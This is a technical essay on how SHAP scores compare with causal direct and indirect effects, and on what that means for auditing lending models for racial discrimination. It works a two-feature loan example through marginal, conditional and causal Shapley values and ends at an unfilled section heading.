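# Why SHAP scores do not separate direct from indirect effects, and what this means for assessing discrimination

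## Shapley scores, causal graphs and the effects of a protected attribute

SHAP is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models, such as the probability that a lender will refuse a particular applicant. It divides the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction among the input features. Each feature's share is its SHAP score. Auditors use these scores, among other tools, to look for discrimination.

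Suppose an auditor finds that a lending model predicts refusal more often for Black applicants than for white ones. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law restricts differential treatment, so the auditor needs to know how much of the gap comes from race itself and how much comes through debt and income that race has affected. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, argues that the remedy depends on the answer. If the model reacts to race directly, the lender should fix the model. If race works through debt-to-income ratios that generations of discriminatory housing and lending have worsened, the remedy lies upstream of the model, for instance in underwriting guidelines or community reinvestment.

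A list of SHAP scores generally doesn't answer the auditor's question, even though it gives separate numbers for race and debt. Explaining why requires a rule from game theory for sharing money among players and definitions from causal inference for splitting an effect into parts.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out the sharing rule in 1953, in a paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009 as *A value for n-person games*. The rule applies to cooperative games, in which any group of players, called a coalition, can secure a certain sum by working together. The sum that coalition S can secure is written v(S). The rule determines how the players should divide the total once all of them have joined.

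A player's contribution is hard to define because it depends on who is already in the coalition. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the solution in a form convenient for calculation. The players arrive one by one in a random order, with every order equally likely, and each receives credit for the amount their arrival adds to the coalition's worth. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over all the orders.

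One of Shapley's own examples is a market in gloves. In a small version of it, one trader owns a left glove and two others own a right glove each. A pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. A trader's Shapley value is the average amount they add across the six orders in which the three can arrive. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she comes first, so she adds a dollar in four of the six orders and her value is about 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove adds a dollar only if he arrives after her and before his rival, which happens in one order, so his value is about 17 cents. A competitive market would price the right gloves at zero because there are too many of them, but the Shapley value still gives their owners some credit.

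In general, for n players, the value of player i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out player i, including the empty one. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: those members can line up in |S|! ways, the players who come after i can line up in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, and there are n! orders in all.

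Four axioms single this formula out.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to the worth of the full coalition.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's value in it is the same weighted sum of that player's values in the two.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same value.

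No other rule satisfies all four. (The 1953 paper had only three axioms, because one of them covered both efficiency and the null player.)

### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this rule. Features take the place of players, and v(S) becomes the model's expected prediction given only the features in S. When no features are known, this is the average prediction, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. As an applicant's features are revealed one at a time, the expected prediction moves from the base value to the model's actual output for that applicant. A feature's SHAP score is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee note that the order matters whenever the model is non-linear or the features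 depend on one another, as debt and race do.

With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

score of race = ½ [ v(race) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(race and debt) − v(debt) ]

The first half belongs to the order that starts with race, the second to the order that starts with debt.

Efficiency now means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy and add two conditions. Missingness requires a score of zero for a feature that is absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. They prove that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, restate the four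 classical axioms for predictions. Linearity, for instance, means that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, a feature's score is the same weighted sum of its scores in those models.

None of these conditions involves cause and effect. They determine how to divide v among the features once somebody has specified v. But a lending model needs a value for debt before it can produce any output, so v(race) has no obvious meaning until the analyst adopts a rule for filling in the missing value. Analysts can choose among several such rules, called value functions, and the choice changes the scores.

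### Causal graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and arrows run from each cause to the variables it directly affects. The graph represents a structural causal model, in which a function determines each variable from its causes and from unobserved outside factors. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, use such models to analyze discrimination.

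Intervening on a variable A, written do(A = 1), means overriding the function that determines A and setting it to a chosen value, here 1. The change passes along the arrows of the causal graph to the variables downstream and leaves those upstream unchanged. Observing A = 1 means selecting people for whom A already equals 1, along with whatever caused it to have that value. Intervention and observation can give quite different answers, and the size of the difference depends on how A is connected to the other variables.

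A mediator lies on a path of arrows from the protected attribute A to the outcome, so A affects the mediator and the mediator affects the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of A and the outcome. Part of an observed difference in outcomes between groups may come from confounders, and an intervention on A would not reproduce that part.

Zhang and Bareinboim give an example in which confounding accounts for the whole gap in hiring rates between religious and non-religious applicants. A company hires only applicants with a high level of education. In this imagined society, education also influences whether a person is religious, and religious people tend to live near religious institutions. A rejected applicant sues, and the court finds the largest possible gap in hiring rates. Changing an applicant's religion or address would not change any decision, because the company looks only at education.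 The gap arises because education influences both religion and hiring. A court that read it as an effect of religion would be wrong about what the company does, although it might still object to the outcome.

Rajamanickam's causal graph of mortgage lending contains both mediators and confounders. The mediators between race and loan denial are the debt-to-income ratio, the loan-to-value ratio, income and credit score. The graph also includes variables missing from the lending records, such as wage discrimination by employers, neighborhood disinvestment and inherited wealth, that influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. These variables confound the relation between the mediators and denial, which makes it harder to measure the effect of race along each path.

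### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians define effects by comparing potential outcomes, the outcomes that the same person would have under different interventions. Let Y_a be a person's outcome under do(A = a), let M_a be the value the mediator would then take, and let Y_{a,m} be the outcome if one set both A to a and the mediator to m. The total effect of moving A from 0 to 1 is the average change in the outcome:

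total effect = E[Y_1] − E[Y_0]

One way to isolate the direct effect is to hold the mediator at a fixed value m and vary only A. This gives the controlled direct effect, E[Y_{1,m}] − E[Y_{0,m}], which can vary with m. It has no indirect counterpart, because holding variables constant cannot remove the direct arrow from A to Y. In epidemiology, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* that the most common method of estimating direct effects, adjusting for the intermediate variable, can be biased. They also showed that a trial that randomizes only the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

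Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, defined both parts without fixing the mediator at one level for everybody. Each person's mediator takes the value it would naturally have had under one setting of A, while A itself may take the other setting:

natural direct effect = E[Y_{1,M_0}] − E[Y_0]

natural indirect effect = E[Y_{0,M_1}] − E[Y_0]

The natural direct effect is the change in the outcome when A goes from 0 to 1 but the mediator keeps the value it would have had with A at 0. The natural indirect effect is the change when A stays at 0 but the mediator takes the value it would have had with A at 1. Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect is zero because the patient would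 not take aspirin without treatment. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin present is positive.

Pearl also applies the definitions to sex discrimination in hiring. The natural direct effect is how much men's hiring would change if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is how much it would change if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women. Pearl thinks discrimination litigation concerns the direct effect. He cites a 1996 appeals court ruling that the central question in such a case is how the employer would have acted if the worker's race, and nothing else, had been different.

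In these definitions, "direct" means direct relative to the mediators under study. If debt is the only mediator in the analysis, an effect that runs through income counts as direct. Nobody can observe Y_{1,M_0}, because it combines two settings of A in one person. Pearl notes, following Robins and Greenland, that measuring it by experiment would require testing the same people twice, once under each condition. Analysts therefore rely on assumptions about confounding, or use interventional effects, a variant defined by drawing the mediator at random from a group's distribution.

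### The loan example

A model with two inputs is enough to show how SHAP scores and causal effects come apart. Let race A be 0 or 1, with half of the applicants in each group. Let M be 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise. Race affects debt: the probability of high debt is 0.2 when A = 0 and 0.6 when A = 1. There are no confounders. The model predicts the probability of refusal as

f(A, M) = 0.05 + 0.04A + 0.20M

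so that there are four kinds of applicant:

| Race (A) | High debt (M) | Share of applicants | Predicted probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 29% |

The average prediction over all applicants is 15%.

Under do(A = 0) the average prediction is 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.09. Under do(A = 1) it is 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.21, so the total effect is 12 percentage points. The direct effect is the change in the average when A goes from 0 to 1 but high debt stays as common as it is under A = 0. The average becomes 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.13, so the direct effect is 4 points, a third of the total. The indirect effect, through debt, is the change when A stays at 0 but high debt becomes as common as it is under A = 1. The average becomes 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.17, so the indirect effect is 8 points, two thirds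 of the total.

The direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect because the model is additive, so race adds 4 points at either level of debt. Suppose the model also contained a term 0.10AM, so that it penalized high debt more heavily in one group. The total effect would then be 18 points, the natural direct effect 6 and the natural indirect effect still 8, with the remaining 4 points due to the interaction between race and debt. Some authors, including Rajamanickam, define the indirect effect with A held at 1 instead of 0. Under that definition, the indirect effect in the modified model would be 12 points, and the two effects would again sum to the total. The two definitions agree in the original loan example.

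The 12-point total effect also equals the group gap, the difference between the two groups' average predictions, but only because nothing confounds race and debt here. If the numbers in the table stayed the same but a background variable influenced both race and debt, and race did not influence debt, the gap would still be 12 points. Intervening on race would then not change debt, so the total effect would fall to 4 points and the indirect effect would be zero. The table alone is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

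All of these are effects on the model's output, which may differ from effects on the lender's real decisions. The output depends only on the two inputs, so an auditor with access to the model can find the direct effect by changing A from 0 to 1, without interference from hidden variables. To find the indirect effect, the auditor must also know or assume how race affects debt in the world. Effects on real decisions are harder still to determine, because a loan officer may override the model, an appraiser may undervalue a house, and the unrecorded influences in Rajamanickam's graph may affect both debt and denial. Race can therefore have a large direct effect in the lending process even if it has none on the model's output.

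### Whether race can be a cause

The loan example treats race as something one can set to 0 or 1, and scholars dispute whether that makes sense. One objection, which Leavitt recounts in *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), comes from the statistician Paul Holland and others, who argued that nobody can manipulate an individual's race. A long tradition in statistics ties causal effects to things one could at least in principle manipulate. Those who follow Pearl reject this requirement. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) cites his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although no one can move it.

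Many empirical researchers avoid the problem by studying the decision-maker instead, for example by varying the name on the résumés an employer receives. In a well-known experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than résumés with Black-sounding ones. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, point out that the US Supreme Court's but-for test similarly involves changing one thing at a time and checking whether the outcome changes.

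A deeper objection is that race may not be something that can change while everything else stays fixed. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that social relations and meanings make up categories such as sex and race, so a causal graph that gives sex its own node, separate from the features that constitute it, misrepresents what sex is. On this view, an arrow from race to debt is suspect because a group's economic position may be part of what makes up the racial category. Changing race while holding debt fixed would then remove part of what the analysis is meant to study.

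Mossé and colleagues accept that society constructs race and still defend causal models. They treat race as a high-level description of lower-level attributes, much as "red" is a high-level description of crimson and scarlet. A bird trained to peck at red things pecks because the object is red, even though every red object is some particular shade. In their model, changing race means changing the attributes that constitute it, and the researcher has to state which attributes those are. Others can challenge that choice on empirical and moral grounds, which seems an acceptable drawback of making it explicit.

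Leavitt argues that there are several well-defined effects of race, and that choosing among them is a substantive decision. They range from a comparison that holds all other attributes equal across racial groups to one that lets those attributes differ as they do in society. The choice can change a study's finding. In Leavitt's reanalysis of an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate under the first comparison and a clear preference under the second.

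In the loan example, with the model as decision-maker, the all-else-equal comparison gives 4 points and the comparison that lets debt vary with race gives 12. Neither figure depends on assuming that race causes debt. That assumption is needed only to call the remaining 8 points an indirect effect of race, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument gives reason to doubt it.

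## Ways to treat a feature as unknown, and the order in which features are revealed

Two auditors can correctly run SHAP on the same lending model, for the same applicant, and get different scores for race, because SHAP is a family of methods. The methods differ in their value function and in whether they weight every order of revealing the features equally.

### Three value functions

Let S be the set of known features and U the set of unknown ones. The applicant's own values for the known features are x_S, and X_U stands for random values of the unknown ones. The three value functions are

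marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) | X_S = x_S ]

causal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_U) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Each method of treating a feature as unknown combines the applicant's known values with many possible values of the unknown features and averages the model's outputs. The methods differ in where those possible values come from.

Marginal SHAP draws the values of the unknown features from the whole population. An analyst can take every row of a dataset, overwrite the known features with the applicant's values, run the model on the altered rows and average the results. The unknown features keep their relation to one another, because they come from the same row, but lose any relation to the known features.

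Conditional SHAP fills in unknown features with values from people who share the applicant's known values. For example, it draws debt from applicants of the same race when the analyst knows only race, and race from applicants with the same debt when the analyst knows only debt.

To compute causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced, the analyst draws values for the unknown features from the population as it would be after an intervention on the known features. If race causes debt, setting race changes debt, but setting debt doesn't change anybody's race. The analyst therefore needs at least part of a causal graph, which marginal and conditional SHAP don't use.

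In the loan example, take an applicant with A = 1 and high debt. The three versions fill in the missing feature with these probabilities:

| Version | Chance of high debt, knowing only that A = 1 | Chance that A = 1, knowing only that debt is high |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 40% | 50% |
| Conditional | 60% | 75% |
| Causal | 60% | 50% |

The causal version agrees with conditional SHAP when the known feature is the cause, and with marginal SHAP when it is the effect. All three versions start from the average prediction of 15% and end at the model's output of 29%, so the scores for race and debt always add up to 14 points, and only the split between them can differ.

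The marginal and conditional rows depend only on the number of applicants of each kind. If confounding alone linked race and debt, those rows would stay the same, but the 60% in the causal row would fall to 40%.

### Which orders count

The Shapley formula gives every order of revealing the features the same weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the analyst choose the weights instead. A feature's score becomes

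φ_i = Σ_π w(π) × [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ]

where π runs over all the orders and the weights w(π) add up to 1. With two features, a single number w describes the whole choice:

score of race = w [ v(race) − v(∅) ] + (1 − w) [ v(race and debt) − v(debt) ]

Ordinary SHAP uses the uniform weighting, which gives both orders equal weight, so w = ½. A distal weighting allows only orders in which causes come before their effects, so here w = 1. Race then gets credit for everything the analyst learns from it while debt is still unknown, and debt gets credit only for what it adds afterwards. A proximate weighting allows only orders in which effects come before their causes, so w = 0, and race gets credit only for what it adds once debt is known.

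Any weighting of the feature orderings preserves efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, but unequal weights break symmetry. Game theorists had already studied such rules under the names "random-order values" and "quasivalues". Frye and colleagues think symmetry is a poor fit for causally related features. If one feature determines another and the two carry the same information, symmetry forces them to share credit equally, although the analyst may prefer to credit only the cause.

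The analyst doesn't need a full causal graph to choose the weights. For a model that predicts income from twelve census features, Frye and colleagues require only that age, sex, native country and race be revealed before the other eight. One in 495 of the possible orders meets this requirement, and Frye and colleagues weight those orders equally. With no causal knowledge, the method weights all possible orders equally.

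Heskes and colleagues note that an analyst can choose the value function and the weighting separately. They use the causal value function with either uniform or distal weights, while Frye and colleagues combine distal weights with the conditional value function. In the loan example, distal weighting gives the same scores under the conditional and causal value functions, because v(debt) drops out of the calculation and the two functions agree on v(race). Under marginal SHAP, the weighting makes no difference in this example, because the model is additive and race adds the same amount whether or not debt is known.

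### The dispute between marginal and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but computed the marginal one. They assumed independent features to make the calculation manageable, and under that assumption the two versions coincide. Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland then developed better estimates of the conditional expectation, arguing that marginal scores can mislead when features are highly correlated. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum trace the later confusion to the mismatch between SHAP's definition and its computation. They consider the work on better conditional estimates a step in the wrong direction, because they think the marginal version was the right quantity from the start.

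Their argument separates an applicant's real features from the numbers that go into the model. Normally the two are equal, but an analyst can enter a different race code and leave the debt figure alone. Whatever race does to debt in the world, the race code in the input has no effect on the debt figure beside it. Intervening on some inputs therefore leaves the others with their usual distribution:

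E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_U) ]

Here Y is the model's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The only causal assumption is that the inputs determine the output.

Janzing and colleagues also give an example in which conditional SHAP credits a feature that the model ignores. Two binary features always have the same value, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first of them: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two SHAP scores must sum to ½. Marginal SHAP gives all of it to the first feature. Conditional SHAP gives each feature ¼, because knowing the second feature's value also reveals the first's. The null player axiom doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the value function v, not the model f, and under the conditional value function the second feature changes the expected prediction.

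Conditional SHAP could give race a score even if a lender deleted race from its model, as long as the analyst kept it on the list of features to explain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index, which the model did not use, had a marginal score of zero but received nonzero conditional scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that such scores could reveal a model's hidden dependence on an excluded protected attribute, but they add that simpler checks, such as correlation analysis, can do this too.

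The main complaint about marginal SHAP is that it runs the model on impossible cases. In the census data that Frye and colleagues use, it can pair "never married" with "husband". The training data contain no such person, so the model's output may be meaningless, but marginal SHAP still includes it in the average. Conditional SHAP avoids this in principle, but it requires estimating how every set of unknown features depends on every set of known ones, which is difficult when there are many features and few people share the same values.

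The loan example contains no impossible cases, because all four kinds of applicant exist. When impossible cases do arise, they are a problem for other methods as well as SHAP. If race and debt are correlated strongly enough, an auditor who changes race and keeps debt fixed will also create combinations that never occur in the data.

Experiments haven't settled the dispute, partly because the standard used to judge the scores tends to favor one version. Janzing and colleagues compared the two versions on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal SHAP came much closer to this value than conditional SHAP did. But in a linear model this value is exactly the marginal SHAP score, so the experiments mainly measure how far conditional scores differ from marginal ones.

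Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They call marginal SHAP "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, and conditional SHAP "true to the data" because it spreads credit over correlated features. Their example for marginal SHAP is a logistic regression that predicts loan default, trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each type of score, reset up to ten of them to their average values one at a time, and tracked the predicted log odds of default. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected because the model is linear in the log odds, so resetting a feature to its average subtracts exactly its marginal score.

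To illustrate conditional SHAP, Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression data from leukemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a sparse model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they spread credit over each group. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when they replaced the sparse model with one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while calculating the conditional scores took six hours.

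Spreading credit over correlated features is useful for deciding which genes to test next, but less useful to an auditor who wants to know what effect race has, because correlation has no direction. Heskes and colleagues' main reply to both sides is that neither version accounts for what causes what in the world.

The example against marginal SHAP is a model that predicts bicycle rentals almost entirely from temperature. Marginal SHAP gives practically the same explanation for two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in fall and one in winter, although 13 degrees is cool for fall and warm for winter. The example against conditional SHAP is a model that predicts hotel occupancy from the season. Conditional SHAP gives temperature part of the credit because temperature is correlated with the season, even though changing the temperature would not change the season. The causal value function gives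 temperature no credit in the hotel example, and in the bicycle example it credits the season for its effect through temperature.

Janzing and colleagues could answer that they never set out to describe the world outside the computer. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, treat the dispute as one about what the model includes. If the model is only the trained function, a feature deserves no credit for its effects through other inputs, but if the model also includes the process that leads from race to debt, race deserves credit for its effect through debt.

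This seems right, so the marginal approach is a reasonable way to look for the direct effect of race on the model's output. Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP can identify the indirect effect, because neither contains the necessary information about how race affects debt.

### What the software computes

The term "interventional SHAP" has caused a lot of confusion. Chen and colleagues write the marginal value function with a do-operator, but they mean only that the calculation breaks the dependence between known and unknown features. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), a paper on the algorithm for tree models, uses the term in the same way, to describe a setting that perturbs features without regard to their joint distribution.

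The "interventional" setting for tree models in the SHAP package computes marginal SHAP. The package's documentation says that this setting follows the rules of causal inference, and cites Janzing and colleagues, but the analyst supplies no causal graph. The setting changes only the values fed to the model, so changing the race code does not change anyone's debt. Heskes and colleagues called their own version "causal" because "interventional" already had this other meaning. An auditor should read "interventional SHAP" in a vendor's report as marginal SHAP.

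According to the 2026 documentation, the package's main explainers behave as follows unless the analyst changes the settings:

| Explainer | How it fills in unknown features | Version |
|---|---|---|
| TreeExplainer, with background data | Values from the background data | Marginal |
| TreeExplainer, without background data | Branch weights from the training data | Path-dependent |
| KernelExplainer | Values from the background data | Marginal |
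| LinearExplainer | Averages from the background data | Marginal |
| Explainer (the general interface), with a background table | Values from the background data | Marginal |

The path-dependent method is a shortcut for decision trees. Where a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the number of training examples that went down it. Those examples have already passed the earlier splits, so the weights capture some of the dependence between features. The result is generally neither marginal nor fully conditional SHAP. Since version 0.47, the stated default has been to choose the method automatically, based on whether the analyst supplied background data, so the same tree model can produce two different sets of scores. The previous default was "interventional".

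SHAP gives conditional scores for a linear model only if the analyst chooses the Impute masker, which estimates missing features from their correlations with the known ones. As an alternative to uniform weighting, the package's Partition masker can group correlated features and restrict the coalitions to fit those groups, which produces a variant called Owen values. The grouping relies on correlation, so it doesn't put causes before effects.

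For a two-outcome classifier built with XGBoost, a tree-model library, SHAP by default explains the log odds rather than the probability. Scores in log odds can't be converted to percentage points one feature at a time, so they aren't comparable with the effects in the loan example.

Other packages have their own defaults. shapiq also uses "interventional" for marginal sampling, but its tree explainer uses the path-dependent method unless told otherwise.

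Even specialists make general statements about SHAP that hold for only one version. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) cite Janzing and colleagues for the claim that SHAP attributes by correlation, so that a feature can score highly just by correlating with a true cause. This description fits conditional SHAP, but marginal SHAP, which Janzing and colleagues recommend, gives a score of zero to any feature the model does not use, however strongly it correlates with the others.

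### How marginal SHAP treats mediators

When marginal SHAP calculates what race adds to a prediction, it holds debt at the applicant's own value if debt is already known, and draws it from all applicants if debt is still unknown. In the second case, the distribution of debt is the same before and after race becomes known. Debt does not change when race becomes known in either case, which is why Heskes and colleagues say that marginal scores can represent only direct effects. Marginal SHAP is commonly described as conditioning on mediators such as debt, but in probability theory, conditioning on high debt means looking only at people who have high debt, which marginal SHAP doesn't do.

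The distinction matters because conditioning can introduce bias. Suppose that race and some unrecorded hardship both raise debt. Among people with high debt, hardship may then be more common in one racial group than in the other, even if it is equally common in both overall. A study of real loan decisions that compares people with equal debt could mistake the effect of hardship for an effect of race. Robins and Greenland identified this kind of problem in studies that adjust for an intermediate variable. Marginal SHAP avoids this bias because it only reruns the model on altered inputs, and hardship is not an input.

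Conditional SHAP conditions on debt whenever debt is revealed before race. In the loan example, learning that an applicant has high debt raises the probability that A = 1 from 50% to 75%. The expected prediction therefore includes part of the model's direct penalty for race before race is revealed, and conditional SHAP counts that part in the score for debt.

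## How an indirect effect ends up in the mediator's score

In the loan example, the model predicts a 29% probability of refusal for an applicant with A = 1 and high debt, compared with an average of 15%. The SHAP scores for race and debt therefore add up to 14 percentage points.

The causal graph gives one way to split these points before any Shapley calculation. The average prediction for all applicants is 15%. Setting the race code to 1 for everyone without changing debt raises the average to 17%. These 2 points are the direct contribution of race. Letting debt then respond to race as it does in the world raises the share of applicants with high debt from 40% to 60%, and the average prediction to 21%. These 4 points are the indirect contribution of race. This applicant has high debt, but only 60% of applicants with A = 1 do. Giving everyone high debt adds the last 8 points, which come from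 debt that race doesn't account for.

The direct and indirect effects calculated earlier were 4 and 8 points, twice as large as their contributions to the SHAP scores, because they compared A = 1 with A = 0. SHAP compares the applicant with the average, and half of all applicants already have A = 1. If only a tenth did, the same penalty would contribute 3.6 points directly. Janzing and colleagues consider this dependence on the average reasonable. A feature value equal to the average can't help explain why a prediction differs from the average, so a value further away should get more credit.

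Changing the reference point halves both effects, so their relative size stays the same. The problem is that different versions of SHAP assign the 4 indirect points to different features.

### The calculation

With two features there are four coalitions. Their values, in percent, are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Race | 17 | 21 | 21 |
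| Debt | 27 | 28 | 27 |
| Race and debt | 29 | 29 | 29 |

When only race is known, the prediction is 5 + 4 + 20 × (chance of high debt). Marginal SHAP uses the overall chance of 40%, which gives 17. The other two versions use the 60% chance among applicants with A = 1, which gives 21. When only debt is known, the prediction is 5 + 20 + 4 × (chance that A = 1). Conditional SHAP uses the 75% chance among applicants with high debt, which gives 28. The other two use the overall chance of 50%, which gives 27.

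Race then gets one amount of credit when it comes first and another when it comes second, and its score is the average of the two:

| Version | Credit to race when first | Credit to race when second | Score of race | Score of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 17 − 15 = 2 | 29 − 27 = 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Conditional | 21 − 15 = 6 | 29 − 28 = 1 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Causal | 21 − 15 = 6 | 29 − 27 = 2 | 4 | 10 |

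An analyst who uses only one order gets more extreme scores. If race comes first, race gets 6 points and debt gets 8 under either the conditional or the causal value function. If debt comes first, race gets 1 and debt gets 13 under the conditional value function.

All these scores describe the same applicant and model. Race contributes 6 of the 14 points, counting both paths, but marginal SHAP gives it only 2 and includes the 4 indirect points in the score for debt. An auditor who took the marginal scores as a full account of race's effect would attribute a seventh of this applicant's extra risk to race, when the true figure is three sevenths. Only the race-first order gives race all 6 points.

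### Reading the mechanism off the formulas

The supplement to Heskes and colleagues' paper gives formulas for any linear model with two features. In the loan example, the model's coefficients are β_A = 4 for race and β_M = 20 for debt. Let γ be the increase in the chance of high debt when A goes from 0 to 1, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Let δ be the increase in the chance that A = 1 when one looks at applicants with high debt instead of low debt, which is 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12. Write Ā and M̄ for the averages, 0.5 and 0.4. Every score is then a combination of four terms:

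direct term: D = β_A (A − Ā) = 4 × 0.5 = 2

debt term: B = β_M (M − M̄) = 20 × 0.6 = 12

indirect term: I = β_M γ (A − Ā) = 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4

reverse term: R = β_A δ (M − M̄) = 4 × 5/12 × 0.6 = 1

| Version | Score of race | Score of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | D | B |
| Conditional | D + ½I − ½R | B − ½I + ½R |
| Causal | D + ½I | B − ½I |
| Race first | D + I | B − I |
| Debt first, conditional | D − R | B + R |

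The formulas require the expected value of each feature to change linearly with the other, which always holds when both features have only two values.

The marginal scores contain neither γ nor δ, so the relation between race and debt does not affect them. They match a formula that Aas, Jullum and Løland prove for linear models with independent features in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019). In that case, each feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so its average over the coalitions is that amount.

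Causal Shapley values give race half of the indirect term. When race comes first, debt can still change in response, and race gets all 4 points. When debt comes first, race can no longer change it. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a paper on explaining an outcome rather than a model's output, explains that fixing a variable blocks any causal path that runs through it, whether the analyst conditions on the variable or intervenes on it. Race's indirect path runs through debt, so fixing debt blocks that path.

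The reverse term is the part of the direct penalty for race that conditional SHAP counts in the score for debt. It appears only when the analyst uses the conditional value function and allows orderings in which debt comes before race. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "causal reversion", since the calculation lets an effect change the distribution of its cause. They say causal Shapley values have the same problem. This seems too strong, because those scores do not contain the reverse term. Their complaint still holds in part, because half of the indirect term stays in the score for debt even though the applicant's high debt may be partly due to race.

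Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), a paper from the lender Capital One, shows that conditional SHAP averages the scores from two incompatible causal assumptions. If race affects debt, race should be added first, which gives race a score of 6 and debt a score of 8. If debt affected race, debt should be added first, and the scores would be 1 and 13. The conditional scores, 3.5 and 10.5, are the averages. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional SHAP treats correlation as causation and that analysts should prefer marginal SHAP. The criticism is sound if the analyst wants to measure effects, but marginal SHAP suits only an analyst who wants the direct effect.

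Using New York mortgage applications from 2022, Rajamanickam estimates that race has a direct effect on denial of 1.9 points and an indirect effect of 6.1, while its SHAP score is only 0.8. He argues that SHAP conditions on the mediators, so their scores absorb the indirect effect. This could explain why the 6.1 points are missing from race's score, but not why that score is below 1.9, because in the formulas the indirect term never reduces race's share below the direct term. A reverse term could reduce it that far. The score could also be lower because it describes a trained classifier, while the estimated effects describe lenders' decisions.

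Applicants with the same debt can get different scores for it. An applicant with high debt and A = 0 has a predicted refusal probability of 25%. Marginal SHAP gives debt 12 points, as before. Causal Shapley values give it 14, compared with 10 for the applicant with A = 1, and the conditional scores are 14.5 and 10.5. The model adds 20 points for high debt in both cases. The scores differ because high debt is less common when A = 0, so race accounts for less of it.

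van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, derive the same formulas for a medical problem, with a gene in place of race and the state of a disease in place of debt. They point out that the gene's score in the cause-first order is identical to the total effect from a mediation analysis. For the loan applicant, the corresponding score is 6, which is the total effect of 12 points multiplied by A − Ā, or 0.5.

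They also simulate a case that the linear formulas don't cover, in which the outcome depends on the square of the disease state. The gene's marginal scores follow a straight line because its direct effect is linear, while its cause-first scores follow a curve because they include its effect through the disease. The model explained 88% of the variation in the outcome. Of those 88 percentage points, the gene received 11 and the disease state 66 with marginal SHAP, 25 and 50 with conditional SHAP, and 48 and 26 with the cause first.

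### Two comparisons

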